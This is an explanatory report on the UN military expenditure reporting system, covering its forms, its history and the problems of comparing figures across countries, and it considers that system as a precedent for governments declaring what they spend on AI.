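# UN military expenditure reporting as a precedent for declaring state AI spending

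## What the UN report asks governments to declare

The United Nations Report on Military Expenditures is a voluntary system in which governments tell the UN each year what they spent on their armed forces. The General Assembly created it in 1980 and invites every member state to take part, though only about a third did so in 2025. Governments that wanted to reassure one another about their artificial intelligence (AI) programmes could similarly add up what they spend on AI, enter the figure on a common form and publish it. Whether that would reassure anyone depends partly on how the military system works, including what it asks governments to declare.

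### Why declare spending at all

Diplomats count the UN military expenditure report as a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that states take to reduce one another's fear and misjudgement. Some of these measures restrict armed forces, for instance by limiting troop movements, but the spending report only involves sharing information. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to exchange information about major military activities. The practice is older than the term, since Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the spending report, lists tested measures in *Military confidence building measures*,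 including exchanging information on military budgets and developing common methods for measuring defence spending.

The reasoning is roughly that a government that does not know what its neighbour spends has to guess, and has reason to guess high, because an underestimate could lead it to lose a war. It arms accordingly, and the neighbour sees the new weapons, makes its own guess and arms too. A published figure gives both sides something better than a guess to start from. In UNODA's words, the short-term aim of such measures is to adjust "potentially inaccurate perceptions of military-strategic motives". One year's figure does little to correct these perceptions, but with ten years of returns an analyst can see whether a rise is a single large purchase or a steady build-up. UNODA's *Military Expenditure* also treats publication as a first step, after which officials from different countries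 may meet, perhaps within their region, to discuss their spending.

This reasoning holds only if the other side believes the figure and the figure bears on what that side fears. Spending is only loosely related to those fears. Puscas cites a UN expert group on outer space that in 2013 divided confidence-building measures into those about capabilities and those about behaviour. A spending total concerns capabilities, but it is indirect evidence even of those, since it gives no troop positions or war plans. An honest figure can also cause alarm, since neighbours may well feel less safe when a state declares that its budget has doubled.

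Puscas found growing support for confidence-building measures for AI, but when she wrote, governments had not begun advanced multilateral talks about what those measures would contain.

### The definition

The UN General Assembly agreed on a common understanding of "military expenditures" in 2011, three decades after it created the reporting system. Its 2017 resolution *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* repeats the wording and renews the call for states to report. The term covers all the money a state spends on "the uses and functions of its military forces", and governments should report it as "an actual outlay in current prices and domestic currency".

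In that wording, "uses and functions" means that money counts if it serves the forces, whichever ministry pays. "Actual outlay" means money that has already been paid out. "Current prices" means the prices of the year in question, not adjusted for inflation, and "domestic currency" means that Armenia reports in drams and Albania in leks. The last two rules make the form easier to fill in, but readers who compare the figures must adjust for inflation and convert the currencies themselves, either at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity, a rate based on what each currency buys.

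*Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military Expenditures* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, 2022) was written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose estimates of military spending are widely used by researchers. According to the guide, a full return covers land, naval, air and strategic forces, any other force able to conduct military operations, the central command and administration, UN peacekeeping, and military aid to other countries, which the donor declares and the recipient leaves out. Wezeman and colleagues acknowledge that states do not use this definition in their own budgets or national accounts, and that there is no universally accepted method for calculating the total. They put participation ahead of comparability, and advise officials to report from their own national accounts and explain what the figures include.

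### Four forms and a yearly calendar

Each February, UNODA sends every member state a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note. In the note for the current round, UNODA (2026) asked governments to report their military spending for fiscal year 2025 by 30 April 2026. Officials log in to a secure website, where each government can choose among four forms according to its accounting system and how finely its budget divides military spending, although SIPRI notes that the standardized form is preferred.

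The UN Secretariat published the returns from the 2025 round in *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), which covered 62 governments when it went to press in July.

| Form | What the government fills in | Returns, July 2025 | Example (fiscal year 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized | A detailed table of types of cost against branches of the forces | 23 | Albania: 34.1 billion leks |
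| Simplified | A few broad types of cost against land, naval, air and other forces | 23 | Bangladesh: 150 billion taka |
| Single-figure | Total military spending only | 7 | Armenia: 549 billion drams |
| Nil | A statement that the country had no military spending | 8 | Andorra |

The remaining government, Qatar, used another format, which the General Assembly also allows.

The standardized form is a grid whose rows fall into four groups: personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, and research and development. These groups are subdivided, and procurement alone has eleven lines, including aircraft, ships, artillery, ammunition, and nuclear warheads and bombs. Ten columns divide the money by branch or purpose, and an eleventh gives the total. The simplified form keeps the broad groups, adds a line for spending that fits none of them, and drops the rest of the detail.

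A government can file the detailed, standardized form and still leave much of it blank. On its form for 2024, Australia put all 14.1 billion Australian dollars of its equipment purchases on the line marked "other" and left the ten named types of weapon and equipment blank. Austria gave a total for procurement but no breakdown by type of equipment. According to Wezeman and colleagues, no state completed the form in full in 2020 or 2021. Counting standardized forms therefore overstates how much governments have disclosed.

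Governments may add explanatory remarks, for example on military spending as a share of the economy, on large changes since the last return, or on defence policy. In 2017 the General Assembly invited states "in a position to do so" to add them. The December 2025 resolution, as UNODA quotes it, omits that qualification, but the remarks remain optional. They often contain useful information, because a total is hard to interpret unless the government explains what it left out.

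The UN accepts returns after the 30 April deadline. Fifteen of the 62 returns in the 2025 report arrived late, the last on 12 June, and the Secretariat still printed them. Later returns go straight into a public online database. Until 2025 the UN published returns both there and in the Secretary-General's annual report. In its note for 2026, UNODA promises to publish them only in the database, and links the change to a wider UN effort to improve how the organisation delivers its mandates.

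### Nobody checks the returns

The UN does not audit the figures governments send. UNODA's *Military Expenditures* says that by publishing them the UN "encourages their verification and analysis", which leaves the checking to outsiders. Fontanel's *United Nations Standardized Instrument for Reporting Military Expenditures* says econometricians use SIPRI's figures instead of the UN's because there is no verification process.

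The 2025 report contains entries that a checker would have queried. The United Nations table lists Kuwait and Liberia among the eight nil returns, although both have armed forces. Albania's grid leaves the summary line for air force investment blank, but the lines beneath it list 452 million leks for electronics and 2.4 billion for construction. These may be clerical slips, and nothing suggests an attempt to mislead. But if errors this visible are published, the system offers little protection against a government that carefully hides spending.

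States also face no penalty for not reporting. The General Assembly "calls upon" states to report and "encourages" those that do not to explain why. States can still come under pressure to keep up a voluntary practice. Puscas describes stern political reactions when states abruptly abandoned long-standing habits of openness, and gives self-reporting to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of such a habit. That pressure seems unlikely to work for military spending returns while most governments do not file them.

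### Money authorised and money paid

Two features of public accounting decide what a declared figure means, and both would carry over to AI.

First, appropriations and outlays differ in timing. An appropriation is money that a legislature has authorised a government to spend, and an outlay is money the government has paid out in a given year. Suppose a parliament appropriates 10 billion in March for a five-year programme, the ministry signs contracts in the autumn, and suppliers receive 500 million by December. That year's outlay is 500 million, so a foreign analyst who mistook one figure for the other would be wrong by a factor of twenty.

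The UN asks governments to report what they actually spent, but by the 30 April deadline many have not closed their accounts for the previous year. Final figures sometimes appear more than a year after it ends. Wezeman and colleagues report that many governments therefore send the amounts planned in the budget. The guide accepts planned figures because they still add to transparency when delivered on time. It suggests that governments supply the actual figures later, either by replacing the return or by including them in the next one. As a result, the database contains both actual and planned spending, and the explanatory remarks may be a reader's only way to distinguish them.

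The UN asks governments to report military spending by function. A functional budget groups money by purpose, such as defence, health or education, whichever ministry pays it out. An institutional budget groups it by ministry or agency, so a government that uses one has to build the military figure itself. It starts with the defence ministry's total, then looks elsewhere for military pensions, paramilitary forces, special funds for buying weapons, and aid to foreign armies. A gendarmerie, for example, may be in the interior ministry's budget. The guide has no strict rule for deciding whether such a force is military enough to count, so each government judges for itself.

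Military pensions made up 39 per cent of the military spending that Argentina declared for 2024, and about 16 per cent of Australia's. If Argentina had paid these pensions through a social security ministry and reported only the defence ministry's budget, its declared spending would have been more than a third lower, with no change in its forces.

### What a state would be declaring for AI

A frontier AI programme is a government-run or government-funded effort to build or operate AI systems near the limit of current capability. A state can pay for one by employing researchers in its own laboratories, giving grants to universities and companies, or buying models and services under contract. It can also pay for the chips, buildings and electricity of a computing centre, or take a stake in a company that does the work. These payments appear differently in the accounts. Salaries recur every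 year, a computing centre costs more during construction than afterwards, and a shareholding is an asset that the state may later sell. The money may also come from the budgets of the defence, science, energy and industry ministries, or from a state investment fund. A budget organised by institution would list these payments in separate places, and few governments are likely to have a functional heading that covers them all.

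Military totals should already include some state AI spending. If an army buys chips or pays for AI research, the General Assembly's definition of military expenditure covers the cost. But the standardized form has no line for AI, software or computing, so this spending is reported under "electronics and communications", "research and development" or "other". Civilian programmes fall outside the definition unless they serve the armed forces, so a government could file a complete and truthful return that omits a large civilian AI laboratory it funds.

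Military space programmes once posed a similar problem. The 2013 expert group recommended that states exchange information on major military spending in outer space. UNODA now encourages governments with military space activities to declare that spending in the explanatory remarks, without adding a line to any form. UNODA could do the same for military AI now, without a new resolution or form, but this would cover only the military share of state AI spending and only the governments that chose to declare it.

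## From a proposed budget cut to a reporting form, 1923 to 1980

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, authorised an armaments yearbook in 1923, and 60 states supplied military budget data for it between 1925 and 1931. The League also tried to reduce military spending but failed, according to *United Nations Efforts to Reduce Military Expenditures*, a history by Michael Spies (UNODA, 2019). The UN's founding states kept that aim in Article 26 of the UN Charter, which calls for keeping the peace while diverting as few people and as little money as possible to armaments. Member states disagreed for the next 35 years about how to do that, and the present reporting form came out of the disagreement.

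### Whether to cut or measure first

From early on, the Soviet Union wanted states to agree directly on lower military spending. Western governments generally expected spending to fall as a result of limits on troops and weapons. When the UN Disarmament Commission deadlocked in the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union proposed to the General Assembly that certain permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by a set percentage. The Assembly voted the proposal down.

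A Western leader also proposed budget cuts. In July 1955, at a conference in Geneva, the French prime minister, Edgar Faure, suggested that states reduce military spending and put some or all of the savings into international development. He argued that looking at spending gave a comprehensive view of military problems, and that linking cuts to aid could partly solve the problem of supervising disarmament. Presumably a government that had promised its savings to other countries would find it harder to spend them secretly on weapons.

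In 1961 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on principles for a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The principles included ending military budgets. Negotiators in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament worked on the treaty from 1962 to 1964 but disagreed about the order of the steps. The Soviet Union proposed specific targets for cutting budgets in each phase. The United States wanted governments to begin by exchanging information on their spending and working out how to measure and verify it objectively.

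In 1977 the Soviet government was still making its case, writing in comments printed in the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977), a report by budget experts from nine countries, that technical studies "only divert attention from a solution to the problem". The complaint had some merit, because experts can debate definitions, prices and exchange rates indefinitely, and a government that does not want to cut can always ask for another study. A percentage cut does not strictly require comparing roubles with dollars either, because each government cuts a share of its own budget. The Soviet government also offered to negotiate the percentage and said it would accept a first step larger or smaller than 10 per cent.

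Western states argued that a percentage cut means little unless other states know what the budget contains. A government could cut its defence ministry's budget by 10 per cent, pay for missile research through a civilian ministry instead, and give up nothing. Canada told the UN that nobody could judge the value of a cut without an agreed way to measure budgets, compare them and confirm that the cut had happened. The Netherlands argued that even honest, equal cuts could have unequal effects. A technologically advanced country, it said, gets more military strength for each unit of spending, so it would lose more strength than a less advanced rival that made the same cut.

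Each side proposed the order of steps that suited it. Britain and West Germany told the UN that they already published detailed military budgets, so measuring first would have required them to reveal little more. A government that published less could have promised a cut that outsiders could not check. The Western objection seems stronger on the merits, since a rival has little reason to reduce its own forces in response to a cut it cannot confirm. But Western governments never said how good the measurements had to be before cutting could start.

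### The 10 per cent proposal of 1973

The Soviet Union revived its proposal in 1973, and on 7 December the General Assembly adopted a resolution in two parts. In resolution 3093 A, it recommended that the Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States) cut their military budgets by 10 per cent from the 1973 level within the following financial year. It also appealed to them to give 10 per cent of the savings to developing countries.

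The aid would therefore have been only 1 per cent of the original military budget, but a large sum for the countries receiving it. A 1971 UN report had found that donor countries' military budgets were about 30 times their official development assistance. At that ratio, moving 1 per cent of military spending into aid would have raised aid by about 30 per cent.

None of this happened. The Assembly created a special committee to distribute the money, but the committee never met because the nuclear-weapon states disagreed, according to the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1980), the report of the panel that later tested the reporting form. Western countries, led by the United States, objected to seeking cuts when nobody had an objective way to compare military spending over time or between countries. They thought comparison was hardest between countries with different economic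 systems. In a centrally planned economy, officials set the price of a tank, and that price could be far from the cost of its labour and materials.

Mexico worried that the subject would become deadlocked and, with later backing from Sweden, started a separate process to study how to measure and compare military budgets. In resolution 3093 B, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for an expert report on the proposed cut, covering the permanent members and other states with large economies and armed forces. Governments could now support the study without supporting the cut.

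In their 1974 report, the experts concluded that governments would have to agree on what counted as military spending before they could negotiate reductions in it. In 1975 the Assembly asked for a further study of four problems: defining military spending, valuing military goods under different economic systems, adjusting for price changes, and converting currencies. In the same resolution it urged the two largest spenders to cut their budgets without waiting for an agreement.

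### The draft table and its critics

A new group of experts produced the first draft of the reporting table in 1976. They based it on military capability, counting activities meant to create present or future forces for use mainly against external enemies. They included paramilitary forces, civil defence and military aid because each could partly substitute for regular forces. They excluded pensions because paying a retired soldier does not add to a country's strength. Governments have not kept to that principle, and Argentina's and Australia's returns for 2024 include large pension payments.

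The experts judged the draft by three criteria. It had to provide enough information to compare countries, ask for figures governments could produce, and make the figures easy to verify. The Netherlands noticed that these aims conflict, because a table that every government can fill in may hold too little information for a useful comparison.

In December 1976 the Assembly invited all states to comment on the draft. Nineteen replied, but five of them (Maldives, Mauritius, Panama, Samoa and Tonga) seemed to regard the table as irrelevant to them. Of the remaining 14, ten welcomed the work on a standard system. The Soviet Union and the Byelorussian Soviet Socialist Republic, which had its own UN seat, objected to the whole exercise. Venezuela doubted that the system could work without an international agency to enforce it, because the UN would otherwise have to rely on governments to supply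 figures in good faith.

Other governments raised practical problems:

- Australia kept its accounts in market prices, whereas the experts wanted costs without indirect taxes and subsidies.
- The United States could more easily sort its spending by type of cost or by branch of the forces than by both at once, and it could not fix its final outlays for a given year until several years later.
- Finland thought the table too detailed for countries with small military budgets, and doubted that extra detail would always make the figures more reliable.

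The nine experts who analysed these comments in 1977 defended the detail because it made the figures easier to verify. Each cell in the table is backed by orders, payments and receipts, which should match entries in the suppliers' accounts. The more cells a government fills in, the more of these records have to agree, and the harder it is to hide something. The experts warned that if the table were cut to a single column of costs, many governments would disclose less than they already published at home.

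The experts described three ways to deal with the difficulty of filling in the form. A government could give less detail, estimate some of the cells, or change its accounts to produce the required figures. The group hoped that all states would eventually change their accounts, which was a lot to ask because governments design their accounts for their own parliaments and ministries. The experts also recognised that some governments would have to publish figures they were keeping secret. They expected negotiators to settle this when states negotiated reductions, and suggested merging some cells in the meantime.

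Sweden supplied the best evidence that the table was workable by filling it in for its fiscal year 1975/76. Swedish officials provided most of the figures despite having little time, and the 1977 United Nations report called the attempt "highly successful". The officials warned that without more precise definitions, a government had some freedom to choose where in the table to enter its spending. Sweden was also an easy case, because it had supported the project and already budgeted by programme in a way that largely matched the table.

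### The trial

The 1977 experts recommended testing the table on states with different budgeting systems and ways of setting military prices. In December 1978 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to run the test with the help of a new Ad Hoc Panel on Military Budgeting. Its seven members came from Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria, Peru, Romania, Sweden and the United States. They included a Swedish defence budget official, a Romanian colonel and the commandant of the Nigerian army's pay corps school. The panel elected the Peruvian economist José Encinas del Pando as chairman.

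The panel first met in May 1979 and finished its instructions that August, and the Secretary-General sent them to every member state in September. Governments were to report actual outlays for the fiscal year closest to 1978, in domestic currency and current prices. They could fill in the main headings, the subdivisions or the most detailed lines, depending on what their accounts allowed. The panel gave them separate symbols for zero, "not applicable" and "not available", so that readers would not mistake a missing figure for no spending. It also asked them to explain any difficulties they had.

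Fourteen states returned figures: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, West Germany, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Britain, India and the Philippines sent opinions but did not take part. The 14 states reported a total of 176 billion dollars, which the panel estimated at 35 to 40 per cent of world military spending in 1978. The United States accounted for about 60 per cent of the 14-state total.

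Nine of the 14 states used the most detailed lines throughout, and four more used them for everything except construction. That was more detail than the UN gets today, when many governments choose a shorter form. But Norway called the work time-consuming because its accounts divided the forces on different principles, and it said that changing the table to match them would presumably be unacceptable to others. France considered the table too detailed and sent a grid based on its own budget categories. The United States also used its own categories, and Mexico added a column for military industry.

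The returns also covered different periods. The American return was for the fiscal year that began in October 1977, while France, Italy and Mexico supplied budget plans for 1980. Any total for the group therefore combined actual and planned spending, in the prices of different years.

### Where the returns differed

A government that filled in more cells did not necessarily report figures that were comparable with those of other governments. Spending on strategic forces is the clearest example. Of the 14 states, only France and the United States had such forces, which the panel took to mean weapons of mass destruction with a long or intercontinental range. France reported its strategic and tactical nuclear weapons together. The United States arranged its main table by military service and gave separate figures for its strategic programme on a different accounting basis. In the panel's summary,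 strategic forces made up 19.1 per cent of French spending and 1.9 per cent of American spending. In dollars, this is about 4 billion for France and 2 billion for the United States. The panel marked the American figure as partial, but anyone who missed the note would have concluded that France spent twice as much as the United States on strategic forces.

Pensions caused a similar problem. The Netherlands entered its military pensions under support, while the United States entered retirement pay under central command. Their command figures were not directly comparable, because only the American one included pensions. Indonesia and New Zealand left pensions out.

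Governments also disagreed about which forces were military. Indonesia's police belonged to its armed services, and it reported them as paramilitary forces, a category that made up 18.7 per cent of its total. West Germany reported nothing under that heading because its law limited the federal border guard to police work. The Dutch placed their Marechaussee, a force with internal and external security duties, under "other combat forces". The panel admitted that it had too little information to tell how governments had interpreted its instructions, and it left the column unchanged.

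Research budgets were equally hard to compare. The Netherlands included research and development in its procurement lines. New Zealand reported all its research spending, including salaries, under research, while Norway reported about 45 million kroner of research salaries under personnel. Spending on one laboratory could therefore have appeared under three different headings, depending on which of these governments funded it, and the same could happen with a state AI laboratory.

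Low pay for conscripts could make an army look cheaper than it was. Italy reported average pay of 1,000 lire a day for a conscript and 30,450 for an officer. To correct for this, the panel asked governments how many person-years conscripts had served and what they would have earned in civilian jobs. Canada had no conscripts, so it renamed that line on the form "regular forces".

The panel made mostly small changes in response:

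| Item | Problem in the trial | Panel's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Civil defence | Sweden and West Germany did not regard it as military | Take it out of the total and ask for it separately |
| Personnel | Austria combined military and civilian pay, and Indonesia entered all military pay under conscripts | List conscripts, other military personnel and civilians in that order |
| Strategic forces | States had no common definition | Use the definitions in the SALT II arms treaty, or explain another |
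| Travel expenses | Norway wanted a narrower heading and Sweden a broader one | Rename the line "purchased services" |
| Ordnance | Sweden found the term unclear | Remove it from the ammunition line |
| Construction | Several states gave only a total | Keep all the detailed lines |
| Service life of equipment | Only one state supplied figures | Keep asking |

Italy wanted governments to report the unit cost of missiles, tanks and combat aircraft as well, to make budgets easier to compare. The panel agreed this would be valuable but thought it raised too many new issues. Other states might have learned more about a country's forces from unit costs than from many of the lines that stayed in the form.

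The problem of converting currencies remained unsolved. At market exchange rates, West Germany's spending came to 19.4 billion dollars. When the panel used purchasing-power parities from a study of national income, the figure fell to 14.2 billion, while Italy's rose from 7.0 billion to 7.3 billion. These parities were not based on military prices, and the panel recommended further study. Other experts took up that work after 1980.

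The panel concluded that the table was practical and needed no more testing, which went further than its evidence. Eight of the 14 states were in Western Europe, one was in Asia, one was in Latin America, and none was in Africa. No centrally planned economy took part, although Romania had a member on the panel. The United States had told the UN in 1977 that the work must include large military spenders from each of the main economic systems. The trial showed that willing governments with market economies could fill in most of the table, but not whether their figures were comparable with Soviet ones, which was the problem that had started the work.

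### A table built for reductions

The table that the panel recommended in August 1980 had three main types of cost.

| Type of cost | Subdivisions | Detailed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | Personnel; operations and maintenance | 8 |
| Procurement and construction | Procurement; construction | 24 |
| Research and development | Basic and applied research; development, testing and evaluation | 2 |

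The designers chose these types because each relates to military strength at a different time. Operating spending pays for forces a state can use now, procurement and construction for forces it will have in a few years, and research for forces further off.

Five columns covered strategic, land, naval, air and other combat forces, and three more covered support, central command and paramilitary forces. Another three recorded military assistance at home, assistance abroad and UN peacekeeping. The last column before the total was for spending that a government could not assign elsewhere. With 34 detailed lines and 12 columns, the form had 408 possible entries, excluding totals, although many would not apply to a given country.

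Only two of those lines covered research. This is odd, because the 1977 experts had argued that limiting spending could restrain improvements in weapons as well as their numbers. Thirteen of the 14 states in the trial gave some figure for research, but only about half of them divided it between the two lines. Sweden warned that governments would probably use very different principles to identify basic research.

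In 1977 the experts wrote that the table's basic aim was to reduce the military budgets of the Security Council's permanent members and of any state that spent on a similar scale. The 1980 United Nations report described standardized reporting as an important first step towards agreed and balanced reductions. It said reporting would also increase confidence between states, but treated this as secondary to negotiating reductions.

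This purpose explains several features that would make little sense in a form meant only for general openness. The form had a column for strategic forces and lines for nuclear warheads and missile sites, which few states had any use for. The panel said that civil defence was mainly a question for countries with strategic forces. It also asked for figures on ammunition used and equipment sold, because an analyst could combine them with several years of purchases to estimate a country's stock of weapons. A negotiator setting limits on a rival's budget would want all of this, which is much more than a small state would have needed to report to reassure its neighbours.

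The panel noted that a voluntary exchange of information and an agreement to limit spending had different requirements for the reporting table, and it called the result a compromise. It kept most of the detail that an agreement would need and relied on the option of reporting in less detail to limit the burden on other states.

It recommended that all UN members report regularly, and suggested that a special international body might collect the figures. On 12 December 1980 the General Assembly adopted resolution 35/142 B, which recommended that every member state use the table to report its military spending to the Secretary-General by 30 April each year. Governments were to send figures for the latest fiscal year with available data. The Assembly also asked for more expert work on refining the table, comparing spending between countries and years, and verifying any future reductions.

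The resolution did not oblige any state to cut its budget. Talks on reductions continued separately in the Disarmament Commission, where Romania had revived the subject. UNODA records that the Eastern bloc still objected to the technical studies and declined to report during the 1980s. The UN therefore began collecting reports without the Soviet Union, which had originally proposed the cuts.

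## Efforts to make military spending comparable, 1982 to 2026

Suppose one government reports that it spent 1,000 crowns on its armed forces last year and another reports 100 dollars. A reader who wants to know which spent more has three problems. The governments may have counted different things, for instance if only one included pensions. They may have counted at different times, because one reported planned spending and the other actual payments, or because their fiscal years barely overlap. The reader also has to convert crowns into dollars at a rate that reflects what each currency buys for an army. Each problem needs its own solution, since even the best conversion rate gives a misleading answer if one total leaves out pensions.

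In the 1980s, UN experts worked mostly on prices. The UN never regularly used the results, and much of the trouble with today's returns comes from what governments count and when they count it.

### Prices from one year to the next

Governments report in current prices, so part of any rise in their spending is inflation. Analysts remove it with a price index. To build one, statisticians choose a set of goods and services, measure how each price changes, and weight each change by its share of spending. Suppose an army spends 60 per cent of its budget on personnel and 40 per cent on equipment. If pay rises by 5 per cent in a year and equipment prices by 10 per cent, its military price index rises by 7 per cent (0.6 × 5 plus 0.4 × 10). If its spending rises from 1,000 to 1,100 crowns that year, the increase after inflation is 2.8 per cent. An analyst who used a general index showing 3 per cent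 inflation would calculate an increase of 6.8 per cent.

Over several years, the gap between military and general inflation can change whether a defence budget appears to grow or shrink in real terms. Singh (2024), writing in India's *Journal of Defence Studies*, cites an estimate that defence inflation in Britain runs about 3 per cent above the GDP deflator, a price index for the whole economy. He notes that India has no such comparison. If a budget grows by 40 per cent over ten years while general prices rise by 2 per cent a year and military prices by 5 per cent, it grows by about 15 per cent when adjusted for general prices but shrinks by about 14 per cent when adjusted for military prices.

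Military price indexes are hard to build because weapons keep changing. If a new fighter costs twice as much as the one it replaces, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase pays for a better aircraft and how much is inflation. A government that wanted to play down a build-up would prefer to attribute most of the increase to inflation.

### Prices from one country to another

The simplest way to convert crowns into dollars is to use the market exchange rate. That rate depends on trade and finance, but countries pay their soldiers local wages. Where those wages are low, spending converted at the market rate can make a large army look small.

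A purchasing-power parity is the number of crowns that buys what one dollar buys in the United States. Statisticians find it by matching items and comparing their prices. If a soldier costs 40,000 crowns a year in one country and a comparable soldier costs 10,000 dollars in the other, the parity for soldiers is 4 crowns to the dollar. If a lorry costs 500,000 crowns and a comparable one costs 50,000 dollars, the parity for lorries is 10. Because the two ratios differ so much, a single parity for the whole budget would be crude. An analyst can instead convert each category of spending at its own parity and add up the results:

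Spending in dollars = S₁/P₁ + S₂/P₂ + … + Sₙ/Pₙ

S is what the government spent on a category, such as personnel, in its own currency, and P is the parity for that category. For example, an invented country spends 600 crowns on personnel and 400 on equipment.

| Category | Spending | At the market rate of 10 crowns to the dollar | Parity | At the category's own parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 600 crowns | 60 dollars | 4 | 150 dollars |
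| Equipment | 400 crowns | 40 dollars | 10 | 40 dollars |
| Total | 1,000 crowns | 100 dollars | | 190 dollars |

The country has the same army in both cases, but its spending looks almost twice as large when converted with parities. Personnel makes up 79 per cent of the converted total, compared with 60 per cent of the budget in crowns.

The right total depends on what the money buys. A government pays for aircraft from abroad in foreign currency, so the market rate shows what it can afford. For soldiers hired at home, the parity better shows how many people the money pays for. The formula works for a mixed budget if imported equipment is given a parity equal to the market rate, as in the example. A state AI programme that paid local salaries and imported its chips would need the same method.

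If a richer country's soldiers are better trained, a purchasing power parity that treats 10,000 dollars and 40,000 crowns as equal military spending makes the poorer country's army look stronger than it is. Low pay for conscripts also distorts comparisons. In 1982, Austria told the UN that its conscripts had served about 33,500 person-years in the previous year. Using civilian wages, it valued their labour at about 4 billion schillings, or about 119,000 schillings per person-year. An analyst can use such a figure in place of the conscript payroll if the government supplies it.

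### The expert studies of 1982 and 1985

In the 1980 trial of the reporting form, purchasing power parities had cut West Germany's total by more than a quarter, but they were based on prices across the whole economy. A new group of UN experts met four times in 1981 and 1982 and, according to the United Nations, discussed price comparison in detail for the first time, along with ways to verify an agreement to reduce military budgets. *Promoting Further Openness and Transparency in Military Matters* (United Nations, 2010), an assessment by UNODA and SIPRI, reports that the group recommended developing parities and price indexes specifically for military spending. The group also recognised that a verification system might be necessary and suggested no substantial changes to the form.

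The General Assembly also wanted the UN's statistical services to publish the military figures routinely. In his report on the 1982 returns, the Secretary-General answered that comparisons in real terms (adjusted for prices) would be possible once military price indexes were available, and that military parities would improve comparisons between countries. Both needed more work. Governments filling in the form that year also had to say whether they had a price index relevant to their military sector.

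In December 1982 the Assembly asked experts to construct the indexes and parities with the voluntary cooperation of states (United Nations, 1985). The United Nations reported in 1983 that it had begun collecting data from a few countries. Officials were also checking how comparable a larger group's returns were, in the hope of publishing a regular statistical series. According to the United Nations, the experts held six sessions between 1983 and 1985 and built indexes and parities for the states that agreed to take part. Their report is dated June 1985, and the UN published it as a study in February 1986.

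The experts had produced parities only for states that volunteered. These were useful, but the original dispute was about centrally planned economies. Although Romania began filing returns in 1985, the Soviet Union did not file one until 1990, so a voluntary exercise was unlikely to settle the dispute.

In December 1985 the Assembly invited governments to comment on the study by the following April and to suggest further steps. The resolution passed by 113 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions (United Nations, 1986), so the 2010 assessment is wrong that all the resolutions on the reporting system were adopted by consensus. The governments' replies appeared in August 1986 in the nine-page *Views of States on the study concerning the construction of military price indexes* (United Nations, 1986).

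Regular use did not follow. In 1987 the United Nations again reproduced the returns it had received, this time from 24 countries. Four decades after the study, the UN still publishes the figures unconverted. Bangladesh's, for example, are in crore, a South Asian unit of ten million.

Several things probably contributed. The experts designed the parities for negotiations on cutting budgets, but those negotiations made no progress. A long-running dispute over whether comparable figures had to come first kept the Disarmament Commission from agreeing on a set of principles until 1989, and even then talks on reductions did not advance. By 1994 the General Assembly was treating the returns as a source of information and confidence, which did not strictly require parities.

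The work was also expensive given how few countries reported their spending. Prices change, so statisticians would have had to collect new data from every participating country at intervals and match the items again, yet the UN received an average of only 23 returns a year between 1981 and 1990. Some governments may also have been reluctant to disclose the prices they paid for weapons, which reveal more than a budget line does.

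### What the 2024 totals contain

Governments also differ in which items they report, even when their returns share a currency, and parities would not have corrected for this. The 2025 United Nations report lists 23 governments as using the standardized form for fiscal year 2024. One of them, Kazakhstan, appears with only a single total, which leaves 22 with itemized grids. Of those 22, 14 entered a figure for military pensions.

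| Government | Military pensions | Total declared | Pensions as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1,429 billion pesos | 3,642 billion pesos | 39.2% |
| Italy | 5.46 billion euros | 29.37 billion euros | 18.6% |
| Austria | 846 million euros | 4,861 million euros | 17.4% |
| Australia | 9.92 billion dollars | 60.99 billion dollars | 16.3% |
| Albania | 5.40 billion leks | 34.08 billion leks | 15.8% |
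| Germany | 7.34 billion euros | 70.11 billion euros | 10.5% |
| Japan | 316 billion yen | 7,725 billion yen | 4.1% |
| Latvia | 19.9 million euros | 1,331.5 million euros | 1.5% |

Pensions may be too large to ignore when comparing these totals, but their share of spending does not show how generous they are. Argentina's share is high partly because it spent little on other things, and procurement was only 2.7 per cent of its total. Countries can also define the pension heading differently. New Zealand's entry covers support for veterans under a 2014 law, which may not match what Italy or Japan counts as a military pension.

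The other eight grids have no pension figure. Montenegro explains that pensions are not part of its military budget, and Belarus filled in an older version of the form that has no line for them. Finland and France left the line blank without explanation. The 2025 report prints the same dash whether a government paid no pensions, paid them from another budget, or could not separate them from other personnel costs. The panel that tested the form in 1980 had given governments different symbols for these cases.

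This affects even a simple comparison, such as that between Germany and France, which both report in euros for the same year. Germany spent 48 per cent more than France according to the totals in their grids (70.1 billion against 47.2 billion). Without pensions, Germany's total is 62.8 billion, which is 33 per cent more than France's. If France did leave pensions out, the second comparison is fairer, and the first overstates Germany's lead by almost half.

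A reader can make that correction only because Germany reported pensions on a separate line. Such a line is useful even when governments disagree about what counts as military spending, because readers can choose whether to include the item. The simplified form has no separate line for pensions. Personnel accounts for 89 per cent of spending in Brazil's simplified return and 17 per cent in Sweden's. Pensions may explain some of the difference, as may the size of the forces or how much equipment each country was buying, but the returns do not contain the figures needed to separate these causes.

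Blank lines for equipment and research call for the same caution. Albania entered nothing under research and development, but it may have done no military research, or paid for it under another heading or through another ministry. France reported 17.0 billion euros of procurement without dividing it by type of equipment, and Australia put all of its procurement under "other". These totals show how much the two governments spent on equipment, but Australia's blank line for ships does not mean that it bought none. Completed lines can also mislead. Ireland's research line contains only its costs for the European Union's common security and defence policy.

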